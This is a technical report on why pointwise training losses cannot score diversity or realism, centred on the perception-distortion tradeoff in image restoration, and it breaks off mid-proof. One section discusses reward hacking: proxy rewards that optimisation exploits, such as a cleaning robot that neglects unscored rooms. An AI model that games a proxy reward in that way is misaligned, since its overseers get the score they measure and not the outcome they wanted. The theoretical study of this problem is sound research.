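# When a training loss cannot see the property that matters to humans

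## What a training loss scores, and what it can miss

A loss function assigns a number to each output of a machine-learning model, with lower numbers for better outputs. Training adjusts the model, usually in a very large number of small steps, to reduce the average of those numbers. For example, when a model learns to sharpen blurred photographs, a formula compares each image it produces with the sharp original, pixel by pixel, and the training procedure adjusts the model slightly to reduce the difference. A reward works the same way, except that higher numbers are better. Developers use some version of this process to train language models, weather models and medical imaging software.

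People who use these models often want something that the formula does not measure. They want a sharpened photograph to look like a photograph, a forecast to include an accurate measure of its uncertainty, and ten story ideas to differ from one another. Sometimes the formula lacks such a property only because nobody included it. But for some properties, a few lines of algebra show why no formula that scores one output at a time will work, however large the model or dataset.

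### Terms and notation

Let y be the input, x the true answer and a the model's output. A *pointwise loss* ℓ(x, a) scores each output separately. The goal of training is to lower L = E[ℓ(x, a)], where E denotes the average over all the cases the model might meet. In *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026) call this average loss the *population risk* and its lowest possible value across all predictors the *Bayes risk*. In reinforcement learning, where a model learns from scores on its own attempts, a *pointwise reward* r(y, a) replaces the loss, and the goal is to raise J = E[r(y, a)]. A *proxy reward* is a reward that stands in for something harder to measure.

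The *policy* π(a | y) is the probability that the model gives output a for input y. A deterministic policy always gives the same output for the same input. The *posterior* p(x | y) is the probability distribution of the truth x given the input y. For example, a smudged digit might be an 8 with probability 0.6 and a 3 with probability 0.4, because the image doesn't contain enough information to determine which.

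The *optimizer* is the search procedure that changes the model. It does not have to find the best policy. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Skalse, Howe and colleagues, 2022) uses "optimising" to mean any search that tends to move towards policies with higher reward, which is the sensible reading here too. Results about the best solution describe what training pushes the model towards, but a real model may stop well short of that solution.

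Lastly, a *distributional property* belongs to a collection of outputs rather than to any single one. Variety is a clear example, because it depends on how outputs differ from one another. Statistical realism is another, and a collection has it when its distribution matches that of real examples.

### Why the average never compares two outputs

Fix one input y. The model has only y to go on, so its choice of output carries no further information about the truth, and each possible output has a definite expected cost:

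c(y, a) = Σₓ p(x | y) ℓ(x, a)

This number depends on the posterior and on the loss formula. It does not depend on how often the model gives this output, or any other. The average loss on input y is then

L(π | y) = Σₐ π(a | y) c(y, a)

which is a weighted average of fixed costs, with the policy's probabilities as the weights. (For continuous outputs such as images, integrals replace the sums.)

The expression is linear in the policy. No term multiplies the probability of one output by the probability of another, so the expression cannot measure whether two outputs are alike. A weighted average cannot be lower than the smallest number in it, so there is always an optimal policy without randomness, which puts all its probability on one output with the lowest loss. If several outputs tie for the lowest loss, mixtures of them do equally well, but no better.

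None of this is new. GX-Chen, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *Using Reward Uncertainty to Induce Diverse Behaviour in Reinforcement Learning*, treat the existence of an optimal deterministic policy as a textbook consequence of maximizing an expected reward. Wang, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Triviality Corrected Endogenous Reward*, derive it for a language model that earns a reward for each word fragment: the average is linear, so its maximum lies at a corner of the set of policies, and a corner is a policy that always picks the same fragment. Scoring several outputs together does not automatically help. Best-of-n training draws n outputs and counts only the best of them, which is no longer linear in the policy. Yet with a single reward function, as GX-Chen and colleagues point out, a deterministic policy is still among the best ones. (If every draw is the top-scoring output, the best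 draw is too.)

In tasks with many steps, the value of a policy is still linear in how often it takes each action in each situation. Skalse and colleagues write this value as J(π) = Σ R(s, a) F(s, a), where R is the reward for taking action a in situation s, and F counts how often the policy does so, with later steps discounted. They call a proxy and a true reward "hackable" if some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. When every randomized policy is available, the pair is unhackable only if one of the rewards is constant or both rank all policies identically. Intuitively, if two linear functions slope in different directions, some step raises one and lowers the other. With a finite set of policies, there are unhackable proxies that are neither constant nor equivalent to the true reward, provided that the visit counts do not all lie on one line. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable*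 (2026) adds this condition to the original theorem. Hackability is a strict standard, because a harmful change of policy can exist without any optimizer ever making it.

### A coin that lands heads 70% of the time

Suppose a model must name the outcome of the next flip, and the loss is 0 for a right answer and 1 for a wrong one. If the model answers heads with probability q, it errs with probability

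0.3q + 0.7(1 − q) = 0.7 − 0.4q

This is a straight line, lowest at q = 1. Always answering heads gives the wrong answer 30% of the time. Matching the coin's 70/30 mix gives the wrong answer 42% of the time, although only the mix produces a sequence that looks like the coin's flips.

If heads is coded as 1 and tails as 0, and any number a is allowed as an answer, the average squared error is 0.7(1 − a)² + 0.3a². This is smallest at a = 0.7, where it equals 0.21. No flip can produce 0.7, but it is exactly right as a stated probability of heads, which is the kind of answer that weather forecasters' scores assess. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) gives the general rule that the best answer is the mean of the forecaster's distribution under squared error and the median under absolute error. For this coin, the median is again heads.

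Gneiting's simulation of 100,000 forecasts of a volatile asset price shows how much the choice of loss formula matters. One forecaster knew the process behind the price and always gave its true mean for the day. Another answered 0.05 every day. Under absolute error, the constant answer won with an average loss of 0.96 against 0.97. Under relative error, a third forecaster who always answered 5 beat both. The informed forecaster lost only because the mean was the wrong value to report under those losses. Using the same knowledge to report the value that minimizes expected absolute error gave an average absolute error of 0.86.

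### Measuring the distance between distributions

A *divergence* d(p, q) measures how far apart two whole distributions p and q are, such as "always heads" and a real coin. It is zero when they are equal and positive otherwise. Three divergences are common in this field.

Total variation, TV(p, q) = ½ Σ |p(x) − q(x)|, is the largest difference between the probabilities that p and q assign to the same event. Blau and Michaeli (2017), in *The Perception-Distortion Tradeoff*, relate it to a test in which a judge sees one item, equally likely to be real or generated, and guesses which it is. An ideal judge guesses correctly with probability ½ + ½TV. Some sources, such as *Optimal Transport for Machine Learners* (2025), omit the ½ from the definition, so their values are twice as large.

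*Implementing Causal Perception* (2026) interprets the Kullback-Leibler divergence, KL(p‖q) = Σ p(x) log(p(x)/q(x)), as how surprised an observer would be if they expected data from q but got data from p. The divergence changes when p and q are swapped, and it is infinite if an outcome is possible under p but impossible under q.

The Wasserstein-2 distance is W₂(p, q) = √(min E‖x − x′‖²), where x comes from p, x′ comes from q, and the minimum is over all ways of pairing them. Like other Wasserstein distances, it depends on how far probability has to move to turn one distribution into the other. *Decision-Focused Optimal Transport* (2026) contrasts Wasserstein distances with total variation and KL, which compare the probability at each location separately.

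Here is the coin under both kinds of measure, with KL(model‖coin) in natural logarithms:

| Model's answer | Right-or-wrong loss | Squared error | TV | KL | W₂ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Always heads | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.36 | 0.55 |
| Always 0.7 | 1.00 | 0.21 | 1.00 | infinite | 0.46 |
| Heads 70%, tails 30% | 0.42 | 0.42 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Neither loss is lowest in the row where the model behaves like the coin. The divergences also give different results for the answer 0.7. Its total variation distance from the coin is the maximum possible, since a judge would spot it every time, but its W₂ distance from the coin is smaller than that of "always heads".

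The table also shows that no pointwise loss can replace a divergence. "Always heads" has a total variation of 0.30 from the coin, and "always tails" has 0.70. A pointwise loss is linear in the policy, so it would score the 70/30 mix of the two policies at their weighted average, 0.42, but the mix's actual total variation from the coin is zero.

The coin is an extreme case because it has no input. A model with informative inputs gives different outputs to different inputs, even under a deterministic policy, so its outputs keep some variety. But it can lose the variety that the input doesn't determine.

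### Indifferent and opposed losses

With a fair coin, "always heads" and a random mix of guesses are each wrong half the time. The right-or-wrong loss is therefore *indifferent* to variety, meaning that its value is the same whether or not variety is present. With the 70/30 coin, the same loss is *opposed* to variety, because its best solution has none and better training removes whatever was there. These labels are this report's own, not established terms. Which one applies depends on the posterior as well as the loss formula.

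With an indifferent loss, a wanted property may survive from earlier training by luck, and adding a second term to the loss can select for it among solutions that score equally well on the original loss. With an opposed loss, every policy that has the property scores worse on the original loss than the best policy without it, so getting the property means accepting a worse score.

Besides distributional properties, a training loss can miss a property of individual outputs, such as accuracy or brevity, when the score has no term for it. Skalse and colleagues give the example of a household robot whose reward counts only whether the attic is clean. Cleaning the kitchen too does not change the reward.

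### How limited effort turns indifference into opposition

Now suppose the robot has one afternoon, and more scrubbing in the attic always adds a little reward. Every minute in the kitchen then reduces the total reward, so the policy that maximizes the proxy never sends the robot there.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, prove a general version. In their model, people care about several attributes of the world, the proxy includes only some of them, and increasing any attribute uses more of a limited resource. If optimization of the proxy converges, every attribute outside the proxy ends at its minimum. If an omitted attribute were above its minimum, lowering it slightly would free resources to raise an attribute that the proxy includes. That would increase the proxy score, so the optimization would not have converged.

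Their example is a recommendation system with four attributes that matter equally: advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity of content and community well-being. The squares of the four may sum to at most 100, so an even split gives 5 of each and a total of 20. If the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and no attribute can go below zero, maximizing the proxy gives about 7.1 of each and none of the other two. The proxy rises from 10 to 14.1, while the total falls from 20 to 14.1. In their simulation, which starts from high diversity and well-being, the total improves at first and declines only later, so early results from such a system would look encouraging. They also prove, under a further condition on the trade-offs, that total utility can fall below any given level if the floor for the omitted attributes is low enough.

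The result is less severe if the AI system keeps part of its designer's objective, as Wang and Huang (2026) assume in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*. They adapt the work of the economists Holmström and Milgrom, who showed in 1991 that workers shift effort from tasks that are hard to measure to tasks that are easy to measure. In Wang and Huang's model, a quality with true value w has weight (1 − λ)w if the evaluation omits it and λr + (1 − λ)w if the evaluation rewards it at rate r, where λ is how far the evaluation drives behaviour. Suppose two qualities, one rewarded and one omitted, each have w = 1, the reward rate is r = 1, and returns grow as the square root of effort. The ideal split of effort is 50/50, but the omitted quality gets 20% at λ = 0.5 and about 1% at λ = 0.9. Its share stays above zero for any λ below 1 because, with square-root returns, the first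 bit of effort is so productive. Without that feature, the model allows the system to abandon a quality altogether.

Both arguments assume that the qualities compete. If effort on a scored quality also improves an unscored one, as when checking an essay's facts makes it clearer, the unscored quality suffers less or not at all. Neither proof shows how often this happens in real systems, which is an empirical question.

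### Failures that more data would cure, and failures it would not

A model can fall short for reasons unrelated to its loss. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), lists several ways a model might do well on its training loss and still act unsafely elsewhere. These include a misspecified reward, but also inputs that differ from the training data, hostile prompts and failures of human oversight.

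Even on familiar inputs a model may fall short of its loss's own optimum, and Jiao and colleagues split that shortfall into parts:

average loss − Bayes risk ≤ approximation error + 2 × statistical error + optimization error

Approximation error arises when the model is too weak to represent the best predictor. Statistical error arises when there are too few training examples to represent the population, and optimization error arises when the training procedure stops before finding the best fit to those examples. All three measure distance from the Bayes risk, but they don't measure whether people would want a predictor that attains it.

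The two kinds of failure are easy to tell apart with the coin. If a model is trained on only five flips and answers with the majority, there is about a 16% chance that the flips include more tails than heads and it answers tails. This is statistical error, and a few hundred more flips nearly eliminate it. A model trained on a million flips never answers tails, and another million flips will not change that. Blau and Michaeli's theorems on image restoration describe this second kind of failure, a limit that holds "regardless of the algorithmic scheme".

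In practice the two kinds of failure mix, and a blurry image or a monotonous chatbot does not show which kind is present. One useful sign is how the failure changes as the training loss approaches its minimum. Errors that come from a weak model or scarce data should shrink, while failures that arise because the loss is opposed to the property people want should get worse.

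## Restoring degraded images: the proof that accuracy and realism conflict

Image restoration includes removing noise from photographs, undoing blur, filling in missing regions and enlarging small pictures, which is called super-resolution. By 2017 several groups had noticed that the algorithms with the best-looking output often scored worse on the standard measures of accuracy. Researchers usually blamed the measures and looked for better ones, but Blau and Michaeli proved that a better measure cannot remove the problem. When a degraded image leaves the original uncertain, no measure of accuracy reliably gives better scores to realistic output, and beyond a certain point, improving either accuracy or realism makes the other worse.

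### Distortion and perceptual quality

Let X be the original image and Y its degraded version. The algorithm receives only Y and outputs a restored image X̂, possibly with some randomness. *Distortion* is the average E[Δ(X, X̂)], where Δ is any nonnegative measure of dissimilarity that is zero for identical images. It is a pointwise loss because it compares each restored image with its own original. *Perceptual quality* is a divergence d(p_X, p_X̂) between the distribution of real images and the distribution of the algorithm's outputs, so lower values are better. This divergence does not depend on which output came from which input. An algorithm that returned a random photograph from an archive, without using Y, would have perfect perceptual quality and very high distortion.

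The definition comes from the real-or-fake test, and the ideal judge's success rate of ½ + ½TV takes only a line to derive. The best strategy is to guess whichever source gives the image the higher probability, and this succeeds with probability ½ Σ max(p_X, p_X̂). The larger of two numbers is half their sum plus half the gap between them, and each distribution sums to 1, so

½ Σ max(p_X, p_X̂) = ½ Σ [½(p_X + p_X̂) + ½|p_X − p_X̂|] = ½ + ½TV(p_X, p_X̂)

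No judge can do better than this one, so a real person's success rate gives a lower bound on the total variation. If people are right 60% of the time, the total variation is at least 0.2.

### A signal with three possible values

In Blau and Michaeli's simplest example, the "image" is a single number that can be −1, 0 or 1, and the input is that number plus Gaussian noise with mean 0 and variance 1. Suppose the three values have probabilities 0.4, 0.2 and 0.4, and the algorithm receives y = 0.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the probability of each value x by exp(−(y − x)²/2) and rescales the results to sum to 1. The posterior probabilities are 0.197 for −1, 0.268 for 0 and 0.535 for 1.

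The best answer under squared error is the posterior mean, 0.535 − 0.197 ≈ 0.34, a value the signal never takes. The same is true at almost every other input, so the total variation distance between the distributions of the estimates and the real signal is 1, as it was for the answer 0.7 with the coin.

The right-or-wrong loss avoids averaging because its best answer is the most probable value, which is 1 at y = 0.5. But even at y = 0, the posterior probability is only 0.292 for 0, against 0.354 each for −1 and 1, because those values are each twice as common as 0 in the prior. The most-probable-value rule therefore never outputs 0, although the signal is 0 a fifth of the time. Half its answers are −1 and half are 1, which gives a total variation of 0.2, so the ideal judge is right 60% of the time.

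Posterior sampling, which answers with a random draw from the posterior, does reproduce the 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 mix, but it is less accurate than choosing the most probable value. At y = 0.5, a random draw is right 40% of the time and the most probable value 54%.

Blau and Michaeli found both failures in images too. They mixed 54,000 handwritten digits with 5,400 blank images, added heavy noise, and computed the best possible restorations under each loss. Squared error gave blurry averages of digits. The right-or-wrong loss gave more and more blanks as the noise increased. Blanks make up only one image in eleven, but the blank image is 5,400 times as probable as any particular digit image, so it is the best single guess when the noise hides which image was the original.

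### Why a better measure of accuracy does not help

Some losses do reproduce the right distribution on particular data. If the signal were −1 or 1 with equal probability and never 0, the most-probable-value rule would output each value half the time, matching the signal's distribution exactly. But if even one value in a thousand were 0, the rule would still never output 0, and the match would no longer be exact.

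Blau and Michaeli therefore ask for more than a match on one dataset. They call a distortion measure *stably distribution preserving* if the estimator that minimizes it still matches the real distribution after every small change to the data. Using the same loss at several noise levels requires something like this. Their Theorem 1 shows that a distortion measure is not stably distribution preserving if the input leaves the original uncertain and only one estimator minimizes the distortion.

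For each input y, the best output depends only on the posterior p(x | y), not on how often y occurs. Suppose the best estimator's outputs matched the real distribution after every small change. Some changes alter only how often each input occurs, so they leave the posteriors and the best estimator unchanged. The real distribution is an average of the posteriors weighted by input frequency, and the output distribution is an average of the estimator's answers with the same weights. These averages can agree under every weighting only if the estimator's answers follow the posterior at each input, so the best estimator would have to sample from the posterior. But under a pointwise loss, a random answer is never the only optimal one, which contradicts the condition that only one estimator is best.

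Ties occur in practice. For example, some developers use a loss that measures the distance between images' features, which are the numbers that the early layers of an image-recognition network compute from each image. Different images can share the same features, and the loss cannot distinguish them. By Theorem 2, if several estimators minimize the distortion, at least one of them has the wrong output distribution. The proof considers some inputs for which several outputs tie and splits the tied outputs into groups A and B. An estimator that never uses A and an estimator that never uses B can both be optimal. They output the images in A with different frequencies, so they cannot both match the real distribution.

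A distortion measure with a single best solution conflicts with realism, if not on the data at hand then on data arbitrarily close to it. When several solutions tie for best, a realistic one may be among them, but the measure scores it no better than the others, so something other than the loss must select it.

### The tradeoff curve

Theorems 1 and 2 concern only the best solutions. To describe everything in between, Blau and Michaeli define P(D) as the best perceptual quality that any estimator can reach while keeping its distortion at or below D:

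P(D) = min d(p_X, p_X̂) subject to E[Δ(X, X̂)] ≤ D

By Theorem 3, P(D) never increases as D grows, and it is convex if the divergence is convex in its second argument, as total variation and KL are. The theorem holds for any distortion measure.

The first half follows immediately because every estimator that satisfies a strict limit on distortion also satisfies a looser one, so loosening the limit cannot worsen the best achievable realism.

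For convexity, take the best estimator at limit D₁, with output distribution p₁, and the best estimator at D₂, with output distribution p₂. For each input, use the D₁ estimator with probability λ and the D₂ estimator otherwise. Average distortion is linear in the policy, so the mixture's distortion is at most λD₁ + (1 − λ)D₂. Its output distribution is λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₂. Therefore

P(λD₁ + (1 − λ)D₂) ≤ d(p_X, λp₁ + (1 − λ)p₂) ≤ λP(D₁) + (1 − λ)P(D₂)

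where the last step is the convexity of the divergence. The curve can bend because distortion is linear in the policy and the divergence is only convex.

A curve that never increases could still be flat at zero, which would mean no conflict. Theorems 1 and 2 make this unlikely by showing that the minimum-distortion estimator generally has the wrong distribution. The curve eventually reaches zero, because random real images have perfect perceptual quality. A convex curve that went flat above zero could never come down again, so if this curve starts above zero, it must keep falling until it reaches zero. Along that whole stretch, any gain in realism reduces accuracy.

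For the three-valued signal, the rules below return 0 when y falls in a central window and otherwise return the sign of y, −1 or 1. They lie on the curve for the right-or-wrong loss and total variation because they return 0 exactly where doing so reduces accuracy the least.

| When the rule answers 0 | Wrong answers | Zeros in the output | Total variation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Never | 32.7% | 0% | 0.20 |
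| y between −0.18 and 0.18 | 33.7% | 10% | 0.10 |
| y between −0.37 and 0.37 | 35.4% | 20% | 0 |

Removing half of the total variation lowers accuracy by about 1.0 percentage points, and removing the rest lowers it by about another 1.7 points. Perfect realism therefore requires a fairly small loss of accuracy here. A deterministic rule can achieve it, because the noise in y makes the output vary enough.

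At the other end of the curve, convexity means that an algorithm already close to the minimum distortion has to give up a lot of realism for a small further gain in accuracy. The last improvements on an accuracy leaderboard may therefore damage realism the most.

The exact curve is known in a few settings, including squared error with the W₂ distance, which *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space* (2021) studies. *Characterization of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff for Finite Channels with Arbitrary Metrics* (2024) shows that the curve consists of straight segments when the signals and inputs have finitely many values. Under squared error, perfect realism can always be achieved with at most twice the minimum error.

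### Sixteen super-resolution algorithms

Blau and Michaeli tested whether real algorithms show the same pattern by comparing 16 that enlarge photographs fourfold. They measured distortion in six ways. Root-mean-square error compares pixels. SSIM and its multi-scale version, MS-SSIM, compare local patterns of brightness and contrast, while IFC and VIF estimate how much information about the original survives. The sixth measure was the distance between the restored image's features and the original's in VGG, an image-recognition network. For realism, they used NIQE, which scores how far an image's local statistics are from those of natural photographs and doesn't need the original.

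In all six plots, no algorithm fell in the corner for low distortion and high realism. Among the algorithms nearest that corner, those with lower distortion had worse realism. This held even when distortion was measured with IFC, VIF or the VGG distance, which researchers had regarded as closer to human vision than pixel error. It also held when Blau and Michaeli replaced NIQE with three other realism scores, and when they scored colour images instead of brightness alone.

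This is good evidence that the conflict matters in practice, though it is weaker than the theorems. An empty corner among 16 algorithms can't show where the true limit lies, since a better algorithm might fall in part of it. NIQE scores one image at a time, so it is only a rough substitute for a divergence. It can also be erratic. One algorithm scored 13.55, far outside the plotted range, and other realism measures gave conflicting results for it. Blau and Michaeli suspect that the measures differ in how sensitive they are to the crosshatch pattern in that algorithm's output.

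They advised reporting one score for accuracy and one for realism, and discarding an algorithm only if another beats it on both.

### Adding a term for realism to the loss

If a pointwise loss cannot register realism, an obvious repair is to add a term that can:

loss = distortion + λ × adversarial loss

The adversarial loss comes from a second network, the *critic*, which learns to distinguish the algorithm's outputs from real images while the algorithm learns to make them harder to tell apart. When the critic is well trained, its score approximates a divergence between the distributions of outputs and real images. Minimizing the sum then minimizes this divergence under some limit on distortion, and changing λ moves the algorithm along the curve P(D).

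The critic scores images individually, so with a fixed critic this would be another pointwise loss. The loss measures a distributional property only because the critic keeps adapting to what the algorithm currently produces. Theis (2024), in *What makes an image realistic?*, attributes the instability of adversarial training to this adaptation.

Blau and Michaeli tested the repair on their noisy digits, with noise of standard deviation 3 and values of λ from 0 to 0.3. As λ increased, the restored digits changed from blurry and accurate to sharp and inaccurate, and the measured points formed a steadily falling curve close to the theoretical limit. One of the denoisers had the same squared error as the most-probable-image rule but far better perceptual quality. Its perceptual quality was also close to that of random digits from the dataset, and its error was much lower. The evaluation somewhat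 favours the method, because Blau and Michaeli measured perceptual quality with the same kind of critic they used in training.

A newer version of the repair uses no critic. Jie, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *An Efficient Training Paradigm for Image Restoration via Improved Fréchet Loss*, pass restored and real images through fixed, pretrained networks and compare the means μ and covariances Σ of the resulting features:

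FD = ‖μ_real − μ_restored‖² + Tr(Σ_real + Σ_restored − 2(Σ_real Σ_restored)^½)

This *Fréchet distance* is the squared W₂ distance between two Gaussians with those means and covariances. The training loss adds it to squared error and a pointwise perceptual loss.

Their most informative experiment holds the features constant and changes only how the loss uses them. Without any feature term, the model's NIQE score on a set of 60 real photographs was 5.11 (lower is better). Adding a pointwise squared error between the features of each restored image and its original brought the score to 4.05. Matching the distributions of the same features brought it to 2.82. So the features help, but much of the gain came from comparing distributions instead of individual images. These photographs have no clean originals, so the experiment cannot show how much accuracy the model lost.

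A separate comparison of 12 methods on photographs with known originals shows the Fréchet-trained model's lower accuracy. The model scored best on five of six realism measures but came eighth on PSNR, a logarithmic version of squared error on which higher is better. Its PSNR was 19.4 decibels, against 21.0 for the most accurate method, which corresponds to roughly 1.4 times the squared error. In a small blind study, 24 people chose among restorations of 20 images by four methods, judging both quality and faithfulness to the input. They preferred the Fréchet-trained model 41% of the time and the runner-up 30%.

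After about 60 GPU-hours, training with the Fréchet loss gave a much better NIQE than adversarial training of the same base model (2.82 against 3.63). After about 150 GPU-hours, the gap had narrowed (2.83 against 3.06), so most of the benefit seems to be faster training.

Both repairs have a weakness that comes from the definition of perceptual quality, which doesn't account for whether an output matches its input. When Jie and colleagues shuffled the pairing of restored images and originals in their loss, the restored subjects visibly changed. A realistic image may contain invented detail, which matters a great deal in medicine.

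### Where the conflict is weak or absent

The conflict disappears if the input determines the original, because returning the original gives zero distortion and a perfect match between the distributions. It also weakens as the input becomes more informative. In the three-valued example, reducing the noise's standard deviation from 1 to 0.25 makes the most-probable-value rule output 0 about 19.8% of the time, almost exactly the right share. The squared-error answers also get close to −1, 0 and 1 but almost never equal them, so the W₂ distance shrinks while total variation stays at its maximum of 1. How severe the conflict looks therefore depends on the divergence used to compare the distributions.

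An algorithm that is far from the limit can also improve in both accuracy and realism. In the comparison by Jie and colleagues, FiDeSR beat an older method, DiffBIR, on PSNR, SSIM and five of the six realism scores. Blau and Michaeli observed that measures of accuracy can agree well with human opinion among weak algorithms but disagree with it among strong ones. This could explain why the field relied on such measures for so long. It also means that a measure validated on mediocre systems may mislead people about good ones.

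Some distortion measures conflict with realism less than others. In the conference version of their paper, Blau and Michaeli report a weaker tradeoff for distances between deep-network features than for squared error. More recently, *Learning a Distance Measure from the Information-Estimation Geometry of Data* derived a distance between images from the statistics of unlabelled photographs alone. It predicts human judgments of similarity about as well as measures trained on such judgments, or better. Theorem 3 still applies to this distance, because it is a function of an output and its original. A better measure can make the curve less steep, but its best solution may still be unrealistic.

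### How well a divergence represents human judgment

The theorems hold for nearly any divergence, so they apply even if we don't know which one best matches human perception. However, they concern differences between distributions, and people may not notice every difference. If d measured only the differences people can detect, loosening the limit on distortion still could not raise the curve, but the curve might be zero from the start, and then nobody would see a conflict. The blur in restored photographs shows that people often do notice. How much they notice, and after how many images, is an empirical question.

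Theis argues that zero divergence is enough for realism but more than most uses require, because it assumes an ideal observer with unlimited examples, while people usually see only one image or a few. In the case of the three-valued signal, each answer from the most-probable-value rule is a legitimate value, so someone who didn't know the true frequencies would have no reason to doubt any single answer. After 20 answers without a zero they might become suspicious, since the real signal would produce such a run only about 1% of the time. A formula that scores each image separately cannot detect such a pattern, however many images it scores.

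It might seem that a single image could be judged by its probability under the distribution of real images. Theis shows why this fails with a coin that is very slightly biased towards heads. The most probable sequence of flips is all heads, yet anyone who saw it would suspect a fault. Theis's alternative is a "universal critic":

U(x) = −log P(x) − K(x)

where K(x) is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs x. A long run of heads has a short program, so U is large and the sequence looks suspicious. A typical random sequence has no description much shorter than itself, so U is close to zero. The critic can also examine a batch of images together, and as the batch grows its average score per image approaches the KL divergence. This gives a range of judges between someone who sees one image and someone who sees them all. No program can compute K exactly, so for now the idea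 is more useful for analysis than for training.

The size of the batch a judge inspects can affect whether a compression algorithm needs randomness. *Lossy Compression, Realism, and Coordination* (Hamdi and Gündüz, 2026) reviews results on image compression, where matching the real distribution exactly requires the sender and receiver to share a large supply of random numbers. If the judge inspects batches whose size does not grow exponentially with the length of the signal, methods without any randomness can achieve the best possible tradeoff. Hamdi and Gündüz think this explains why existing neural compression systems have not needed much shared randomness.

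Developers rarely compute a divergence directly on images. *Flow Map Denoisers* (2026) names the usual substitutes, including the Fréchet inception distance (FID), the Fréchet distance computed on features from the Inception network. These substitutes can fail when a model is trained to optimize them directly. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation* (2026), the model with the lowest FID, 0.81, did not produce the best-looking images. *AdvFD* (2026) describes visible noise that lowered FID from 3.31 to 2.56 while making the images worse.

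Fukiage (2026), in *Do Generative Priors Align with Human Naturalness Perception?*, tested more directly whether the distributions that image models learn reflect what people find natural. Observers rated faces with the eyes and mouth flipped upside down, and computer-generated scenes with inconsistent shadows, reflections or lighting, along with the unaltered versions. Fukiage then measured how well 25 image and video models removed noise from the same pictures, and used each model's error to estimate how improbable the picture was under that model.

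The raw errors had almost no relation to the ratings, with median correlations between −0.20 and 0.24, because they mostly reflected the content and complexity of the scene. The *change* in error between the original and altered versions of the same picture matched the change in people's ratings much better, with correlations of up to 0.84 for faces and 0.64 for scenes, although the median model reached only 0.75 and 0.33. However, people objected strongly to reflections of slightly the wrong colour, which barely changed the models' errors. Still, models trained only on images evidently learn a good deal about what looks natural to people, even if their raw probabilities are a poor measure of it.

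In Fukiage's results, five standard realism scores had median correlations with human ratings of only 0.09 for faces and 0.01 for scenes. They included NIQE and BRISQUE, which Blau and Michaeli used in their super-resolution comparisons. Such scores are meant to detect blur, noise and compression damage, and the altered pictures contained little of that. The realism axis in those comparisons therefore reflects texture and sharpness, but an algorithm could do well on it while giving someone an upside-down mouth.

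## A noisy signal worked through: what realism costs in accuracy

Blau and Michaeli's general theorems show that accuracy and realism conflict, but not how much less accurate a realistic answer must be. For squared error, Blau and Michaeli also prove an upper limit on the drop in accuracy, and there is an exact formula for the drop if realism is measured by the W₂ distance. Both results are easiest to follow when the signal is a single number, because every quantity can be worked out by hand.

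### Perfect realism costs at most twice the minimum error

The posterior for a given input y has mean m and variance v. The answer that minimizes expected squared error is m, and its expected squared error is v.

Now answer with a posterior sample X̂ instead. Given y, the truth X also follows the posterior, and X̂ is independent of it because the sampler has only y and its own random numbers to work with. The sample and the truth are therefore two independent draws from one distribution, and

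E[(X − X̂)² | y] = E[(X − m)² | y] + E[(X̂ − m)² | y] − 2E[(X − m)(X̂ − m) | y] = v + v − 0

The last term is zero because the two deviations are independent and each averages zero. Averaged over all inputs, the sample's squared error is exactly twice the minimum. The samples also have the right distribution, as they did for the three-valued signal. Perfect realism therefore never requires more than twice the minimum squared error, which lowers PSNR by about 3 decibels. The same proof works for images if v is the sum of all the pixels' variances.

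Blau and Michaeli compared 16 super-resolution algorithms and noticed that the most realistic ones had root-mean-square errors nearly √2 times the lowest, or about twice the squared error. This is suggestive but doesn't confirm the relationship, because none of the algorithms is known to reach either the true minimum error or perfect realism.

### A Gaussian signal with Gaussian noise

Let X be a Gaussian signal with mean 0 and variance 1, and let the input be Y = X + N, where N is independent Gaussian noise with variance 1. The posterior of X given Y is Gaussian with mean Y/2 and variance ½. The mean is half of Y because signal and noise have equal variance, so on average half of any observed value is noise.

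An estimate of the form aY has squared error

E[(X − aY)²] = 1 − 2a + 2a²

This is smallest at a = ½, where it equals 0.5. But Y has variance 2, so the estimates Y/2 have a standard deviation of 0.707, compared with 1 for the real signal. They bunch too closely around zero, which is the one-dimensional version of blur. The W₂ distance between two Gaussians with the same mean is the difference between their standard deviations, here 0.293. An ideal judge who saw a single value could correctly identify it as an estimate or a real signal about 58% of the time.

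Scaling the estimate from Y/2 to Y/√2 restores a standard deviation of 1, so the outputs match the real distribution exactly. The error rises from its minimum of 0.5 to 2 − √2 ≈ 0.586, an increase of 17%. Posterior sampling, which adds fresh noise of variance ½ to Y/2, also matches the distribution exactly, but its error is 1.0, twice the minimum.

| Answer | Squared error | Standard deviation of outputs | W₂ distance from real signals |
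| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Y/2, the posterior mean | 0.500 | 0.707 | 0.293 |
| 0.604Y, halfway between Y/2 and Y/√2 | 0.521 | 0.854 | 0.146 |
| Y/√2, the stretched estimate | 0.586 | 1 | 0 |
| Posterior sample | 1.000 | 1 | 0 |
| Y, the input unchanged | 1.000 | 1.414 | 0.414 |
| Random signal, ignoring Y | 2.000 | 1 | 0 |

By squared error, a posterior sample is no better than handing back the noisy input.

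### The exact curve

No estimator can match the real distribution here with an error below 0.586. This follows from a formula that Freirich, Michaeli and Meir proved in *A Theory of the Distortion-Perception Tradeoff in Wasserstein Space*. They read the tradeoff curve with its axes swapped. D(P) is the lowest squared error of any estimator whose outputs lie within a W₂ distance P of the real distribution:

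D(P) = D* + [max(0, P* − P)]²

Here X* is the posterior mean, D* is its squared error (the minimum possible), and P* is the W₂ distance between the distribution of X* and that of real signals. The formula holds for any signal and any degradation, as long as the variances are finite. In the Gaussian example, D* = 0.5 and P* = 0.293, so D(0) = 0.5 + 0.293² = 0.586.

The proof that no estimator does better takes three steps:

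1. The error of any estimator X̂ splits into two parts, E‖X − X̂‖² = D* + E‖X̂ − X*‖². The cross term vanishes for the same reason as in the factor-of-two proof. For each input, X − X* averages zero, and X̂ has no access to it.
2. The second part is at least the squared W₂ distance between the distributions of X̂ and X*. That distance is a minimum over all ways of pairing the two sets of values, and the estimator supplies only one such pairing.
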